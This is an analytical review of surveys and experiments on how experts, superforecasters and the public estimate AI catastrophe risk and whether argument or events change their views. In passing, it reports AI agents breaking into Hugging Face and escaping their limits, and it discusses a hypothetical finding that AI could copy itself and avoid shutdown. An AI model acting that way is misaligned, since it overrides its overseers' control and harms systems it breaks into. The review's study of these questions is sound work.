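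So even if the superforecasters had been certain of such AI by 2070, their estimate of the risk would still have been only a sixth of the experts'. Their expectation of slower progress explains some of the original ninefold gap in that survey, but not most of it. The superforecasters' mistakes on the benchmarks are a good reason for them to raise their estimates somewhat, but not to adopt the experts' figure.

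The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about AI. This is weak evidence either way, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

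### A smaller debate between people chosen to disagree

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a much more intensive format. According to Hadshar, it recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

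The question was about "existential catastrophe", which covered extinction and also a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outthinks humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
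| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics' estimates hardly changed. The concerned group's median fell by five points, but not all of that was due to the debate. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after GPT-4.

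Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement didn't come from misunderstanding. Both expected very capable AI this century, but the sceptics thought that AI would take much longer to overtake humans in every respect, that it would rarely develop goals that lead to extinction, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond better to the danger. The two groups' estimates of the risk over a thousand years were surprisingly close, though that question also counted large falls in population or well-being that stop short of extinction.

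The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after more intelligent humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, so another well-reasoned step was unlikely to persuade them.

The sceptics said that demonstrations would change their estimates. The organisers had asked everyone to look for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was a finding by an evaluator such as METR that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but that they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening.

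That combination makes it hard for the groups to converge. A consistent estimate already averages over both possibilities, so if *x* is the sceptics' estimate should the event not happen:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%, which gives *x* ≈ 0.09%.

The sceptics therefore saw a 99% chance that their estimates would barely change by 2030. The institute calculated that, for a representative pair of participants, this crux would on average close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

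Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. The organisers think this is mainly because people would take such a change as a sign that important new information had emerged. Relying on peers in this way could also keep a group's estimates from changing, if each member waits for the others to change first.

These results come from people selected because they disagreed strongly, and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, suggested many of the concerned participants. People with such settled views are probably among the hardest to persuade. A researcher who has barely thought about the subject may react differently.

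### One evening at Harvard

At a Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may be better at understanding what people want. The audience, which included some people who were new to the arguments, asked questions for the rest of the event.

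*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares themselves, compares 89 people's survey answers from before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer afterward, and six gave a lower one.

The reported median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, partly because of the answer options. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range, so the median rose 20 points when the median answer moved up one range.

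| How much people had heard about the arguments before | Number | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who were less familiar with the arguments changed their estimates more. This is the study's most useful result, and it could help explain why the institute's forecasters changed theirs so little. The fall in the experts' estimates is not meaningful by itself, because it comes from two people.

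The study has no comparison group, though, and everyone had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. They answered the second survey minutes after listening to a speaker who wanted them to give a high number. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please him but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares take rising confidence among people who changed their estimates as a sign that their beliefs really changed, but people who were only impressed by a good speaker would probably also feel more confident. There was no follow-up survey weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the change lasted.

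### Testing messages on the public

Only one of the studies of public messages is a proper experiment on people's beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its present harms or emphasised its benefits. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results.

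The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Critics of extinction warnings had feared that worry about immediate harms would fall. In every condition, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

Because the groups saw different headlines at the same time, outside news can't explain the difference between them. But a headline contains very little argument, and the experiments measured concern soon after people read it. They don't show whether anyone changed their estimate of the probability of extinction, or whether the concern lasted a month.

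Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, are more pessimistic about extinction warnings. They mostly argue for a campaign strategy rather than report an experiment. They claim that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They therefore recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children.

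An October 2025 study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person repeatedly saw sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and existential risk last, though existential risk ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This ranking shows which messages people prefer, but the researchers didn't measure anyone's views before and after, so it doesn't show which messages change minds. Even the message ranked last could still work. The result is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's, because extinction headlines can raise concern about extinction while jobs remain the more compelling subject.

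Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that such warnings fail to engage the public also looks partly wrong now, because Jacob Coxon's post about extinction reached an enormous audience the following September. The size of that audience doesn't show whether the post produced lasting political pressure, which is what they care about most.

The third study is the least rigorous but has the most suggestive result. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripted messages to focus groups of liberals and conservatives, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this script fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

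For the second round, Engagious replaced the company leaders with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

Engagious gives no figures for the size of this effect, and it had changed other parts of the script too. For example, the new version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. No groups heard the two versions side by side, so the improvement can't be attributed to the break-in. Still, the conservatives in these groups reacted much as the sceptical forecasters had said they themselves would, finding predictions not very persuasive and giving more weight to something an AI system had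 actually done.

### Argument, events or experience

Argument has been fairly tested on sceptical forecasters and has barely changed their estimates. The case that events would change them rests mostly on what the sceptics said would change their minds, which people can't always predict. The institute could test this by asking the same 11 sceptics for new estimates after the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in doesn't meet the crux about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but it is a real demonstration of agents escaping their limits.

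The evidence that events change people's estimates is slightly stronger for those who were already concerned. Three of them said they updated because the reaction to GPT-4 made them less worried. An alarming advance in AI can therefore lower some people's estimates if it also prompts governments to act.

None of these studies tested ordinary AI researchers. The best evidence about them still comes from AI Impacts' surveys, in which new AI systems seem to have shortened researchers' timelines without changing their median estimate of the risk. Direct experience of the models clearly mattered to Hinton and Bengio, but two cases are weak evidence about the whole field.

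For the public, the evidence that argument changes views is stronger than the evidence for events or personal experience, because Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can separate cause from coincidence. The experiments showed a short-term rise in concern. Events more plausibly caused the large and lasting rise in unease during 2023, since nobody has shown that the effect of a single headline lasts for years. The evidence for personal experience is weakest, because it comes from comparing users of AI tools with non-users, who may also differ in age.

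Events and arguments are also hard to separate outside an experiment. Most of Engagious' participants learned about the break-in several weeks after it happened, from a script written to persuade them.

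## What happens when experts and the public answer the same questions

Experts give higher probabilities of a serious AI accident than the public does in surveys by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). But when Pew Research Center asks how people feel about AI, the public is far more worried than experts are. Unlike most comparisons of experts and the public, these surveys ask both groups the same questions.

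### How LEAP chooses its members and questions

Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They recruited highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy researchers. More than half of the 76 computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. LEAP's experts therefore tend to have established reputations, whereas AI Impacts wrote to anyone who had published at certain conferences. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also joined the LEAP panel.

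LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. About a fifth of the panel's experts and a quarter of its public members did not take part in that wave.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the surveys roughly once a month. It prefers questions whose answers people can eventually check, such as how much of Americans' working time will involve generative AI in 2030. Members give low, middle and high forecasts for quantities like this. The median expert's middle forecast was 18% of work hours. The low forecast was 9%, which means the median expert saw a 75% chance that the true figure will be at least 9%.

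These extra forecasts let the institute separate people's uncertainty about their own answers from their disagreement with one another. In the first three waves, each accounted for about half of the variation. Even if the experts had all given the same middle forecasts, much of the uncertainty would have remained.

The public usually expects less AI progress than experts do. In the first three survey waves, it predicted less progress in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%, with no clear difference in the rest. On work hours, for example, the public's median was 10%, lower than the experts'. One exception comes from a survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, in which panel members predicted when three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. The public's median was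 the end of 2031, a year earlier than the experts'.

This general pattern affects forecasts of catastrophe too, because someone who expects weaker AI has less reason to think it will cause a disaster.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

LEAP's 23% figure for "rapid" progress, which the institute first reported as a probability, came from a first-wave question. Members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would choose each.

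The institute asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes this from two questions it had been mixed up with: how likely rapid progress is, and how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" more often than the other options.

The answers can be far apart. Suppose a panel member expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't. If *p* is her probability of rapid progress, the share she should predict is:

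0.9 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

For this to equal 23%, *p* must be about 4%. If she trusted the whole panel to judge correctly, the same answer would mean *p* was 23%. We can't tell from the prediction alone which she believes.

The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and had no reminder at the end of what respondents had to predict. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, later admitted that he had misread it. Correcting the report's wording can't fix answers from people who misread the question.

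The institute asked indirectly, about the panel's votes, because researchers can count the votes and score predictions about them, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, also argued that each of the report's five main findings had several pieces of evidence behind it. titotal accepts that the error doesn't invalidate the rest of the report, and suggests asking directly about rapid progress and adding separate questions that researchers can score.

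One question in the eighth wave was about the probability that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert's answer was 80%. This question avoided part of the problem because the answer is a probability, though it still depends on how the panel will judge.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, also objects that respondents had no option slower than the slow scenario, even though it includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. Bouchard thinks this could have pushed everyone's answers towards faster progress. The objection is also relevant to LEAP's catastrophe forecasts, because LEAP asks members to assume slow or rapid progress in some of them.

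So far, though, the panel's experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, years ahead of the median forecast. The score is a rough measure, since the set has only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five.

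### How likely each group thinks harm is

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about disasters of two sizes in LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The smaller was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

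The public was much less pessimistic than either group of forecasters. Fifty deaths is a low threshold, since a single airliner crash can kill more. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Fewer expected military systems to be the cause. People who don't follow AI closely may not think of these ordinary failures when they imagine an AI disaster.

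Experts and superforecasters also thought that if such an event happens, there is a 50% chance it will happen by 2035 and a 25% chance it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives the experts an overall probability of roughly 31% by 2035 (0.62 × 0.5) and 16% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25).

The larger disaster was one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' medians without assumptions about how fast AI will improve. The table compares them with the medians under slow and rapid progress up to 2030.

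| Experts' median probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI-caused catastrophe, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI-caused catastrophe, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, no assumption | | 4.2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, if progress is rapid | | | 15% |

Experts thought the smaller event was about thirty times as likely as the catastrophe by 2050. Most of them can therefore expect a serious AI accident without expecting anything close to extinction. Some forecasters wrote that early disasters would lead governments to introduce protective rules before anything worse happened.

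The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't meet the forecast's condition, because Anthropic had already released both models, but it showed that a government was willing to intervene.

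The experts' median is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for both 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Forecasters who disagreed about the level of risk still agreed that faster progress would raise it by leaving society less time to adapt. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of speed, because someone imagining rapid progress may also be imagining fiercer competition between countries, which could itself add danger.

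The institute also calculated how much of each expert's estimate of total catastrophe risk came from AI. The median share was 67% assuming rapid AI progress and about 30% assuming slow progress. Some forecasters expected AI to become so involved in everything that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the risks unrelated to AI were large in themselves.

Subtracting one median from the other is crude, but it leaves about five percentage points of risk from other causes by 2100, whether or not AI progress is rapid. Experts apparently don't expect rapid AI progress to do much to reduce risks such as pandemics or nuclear war.

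The 5% forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 matches the 5% median that AI researchers gave AI Impacts for extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the events are different. LEAP's definition includes disasters far short of extinction but requires mass death, so it excludes futures in which people survive but lose control to AI or to a dictator who uses it. The experts took political dangers seriously, giving a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

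In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models a similar catastrophe question. Their median estimates were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, with the last two well over twice the experts' figures. Individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute gives these forecasts some weight because in July a model had matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark. But a good forecasting record doesn't prove that either models or superforecasters are accurate about 2100.

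The ninth wave provides only a baseline for the panel's views on catastrophe, and it closed before the Hugging Face break-in, the September warnings and METR's report on Anthropic. The institute would have to ask the same members again to find out whether any of these events changed their views.

### Who changed their answers

The first question LEAP repeated was about AI's impact on society by 2040, good or bad. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Members divide 100% probability among the levels, and the institute calculates each member's expected level, which is the average of the levels weighted by these probabilities. Someone who gives 50% each to levels 7 and 8, for example,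 has an expected level of 7.5.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked this in summer 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and 264 of the experts and superforecasters answered both times.

| Group | Mean expected level, summer 2025 | Mean expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

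All three groups moved up, but by very different amounts. In 2025, superforecasters most often rated level 7, the level of credit cards, as most likely. Nine months later, in 2026, they most often chose level 8, the level of electricity, which is where the experts had started. The share of experts who rated level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast. One point on the scale separates electricity from agriculture, so this group could include people who revised their view of AI a great deal.

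The next table shows how the gaps between groups changed and how much the same groups differed on the chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage.

| Pair of groups | Gap in expected impact, 2025 | Gap in expected impact, 2026 | Gap in chance of a harmful event by 2050 (asked once) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and superforecasters | 0.36, experts higher | 0.17, experts higher | 8 points, superforecasters higher |
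| Experts and public | 0.68, experts higher | 0.81, experts higher | 27 points, experts higher |
| Superforecasters and public | 0.32, superforecasters higher | 0.64, superforecasters higher | 35 points, superforecasters higher |

Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI's impact converged, and both ended up further above the public's. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled. The gap between experts and the public grew much less, and without margins of error it is hard to be confident that this increase is real.

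Superforecasters may have raised their estimates most because they were among those who had underestimated AI progress most, according to Todd's comparison of past predictions with what happened. The public had also underestimated it badly but hardly changed its estimates, perhaps because most people, unlike superforecasters, are not used to checking their forecasts against events. Superforecasters may also have moved closer to the experts after the institute published the first results in November 2025, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the experts were raising their estimates too.

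None of this measures catastrophe risk directly, because AI could reach level 9 either by curing most diseases or by killing a tenth of humanity. But in the experts' forecasts, greater capability goes with greater danger, so a group that starts to expect more powerful AI may also start to see more risk.

### Pew's experts and the American public

In 2024, Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to about 1,000 AI experts in the United States and a national sample of adults. The comparison, published in April 2025, covers attitudes rather than forecasts.

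| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
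| Highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | 58% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

The largest gap, 52 points, is on whether people expect AI to benefit them personally. This is unsurprising, since many of the experts earn their living from AI, while an office worker or illustrator may see it as competition. The experts' optimism about AI's effect on the country could partly reflect their own good prospects, though they also know more about what AI can do.

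Experts and the public gave nearly identical answers on the last four items. Experts who are enthusiastic about AI still worry about its errors and biases, and most of them fear weak regulation more than excessive regulation. Most people in both groups would sympathize with a proposal for stricter AI rules.

Pew found its experts through AI conferences, so they are much more like AI Impacts' respondents than like safety specialists, whose median estimate of catastrophe risk at a 2026 summit was 25%. None of the questions in the table mentions extinction, so the 36-point gap in concern can't show that experts think a catastrophe is less likely than the public does.

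Pew has continued to survey the public, and 52% of adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026, almost the same share as in 2024. This doesn't show whether the gap between experts and the public has changed, because experts might have become more worried or more enthusiastic after the advances of 2025 and 2026.

### How the answer flips

In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked nearly the same question as Pew about AI's impact on the US over the next 20 years, and found a gap between experts and the public of about 16 points, compared with 39 in Pew's survey. The experts' answers were similar, with 57.5% of LEAP's and 56% of Pew's expecting a somewhat or very positive impact. Most of the difference came from the public, 42% of whom expected a positive impact in LEAP's survey, compared with 17% in Pew's.

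The public is very unlikely to have warmed to AI and converged with experts between 2024 and 2026, because Pew's series shows no warming and YouGov found Americans becoming more negative about AI's effect on society. Pew and LEAP probably reached different kinds of people. LEAP's public members are unusually committed survey participants, and weighting by age or education can't correct for that. Different answer options could also explain some of the gap between the two surveys' results.

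Even within LEAP, experts can look more optimistic than the public on one question and more pessimistic on another. In the eighth wave, experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to be good for the country. In the ninth, a few weeks later, they gave a much higher probability than the public did of a deadly or very costly AI event.

Experts' forecasts of large benefits and of catastrophe are consistent if they expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth wave, which was about possible benefits. The median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 would be 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress.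 In the previous wave, the experts gave a 10% chance that the same rapid progress would lead to a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

Superforecasters are an even clearer example. They gave the highest probability of a harmful event, at 70%, and were also the most likely to expect AI to be good for the country, at 69.8%. They evidently thought the benefits would probably outweigh even a serious accident.

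The groups line up differently again on narrower subjects:

| Effect of AI on people over the next 20 years | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

On problem-solving, experts and superforecasters agree, and the public differs from both. On relationships, experts and the public agree, and superforecasters differ from both. General enthusiasm for AI explains the problem-solving row reasonably well but not the relationships row.

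The choice of experts affects the results as much as the choice of question. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, about 30 AI experts gave a median probability of 12% that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave 5% for a catastrophe of the same size. The lower figure doesn't show that experts became less worried, because the tournament's AI experts were a small group, many with ties to effective altruism, while LEAP's include many economists and policy researchers. The tournament's superforecasters gave about 2%, so LEAP's experts fell between the tournament's two groups.

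Company leaders' risk estimates can be much higher than those of any of these groups. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts its experts' 2% estimate for a catastrophe by 2050 with a 25% chance of human extinction that it attributes to Dario Amodei. But Amodei gave 25% as the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides extinction, so some of the apparent gap comes from the difference in wording.

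The public can appear more or less worried than experts, depending on which experts are used for comparison. In the American research that Rethink Priorities described, the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%. That is about three times AI researchers' 5%, but lower than safety specialists' 25%. Neither ratio is reliable, because the three surveys differed in wording and date, and the public's estimates can fall sharply when researchers offer odds instead of percentages. For a fair test, researchers would ask AI researchers, safety specialists and a random sample of the public the same question, with the same response format, in the same month, then ask the same people again a year later.
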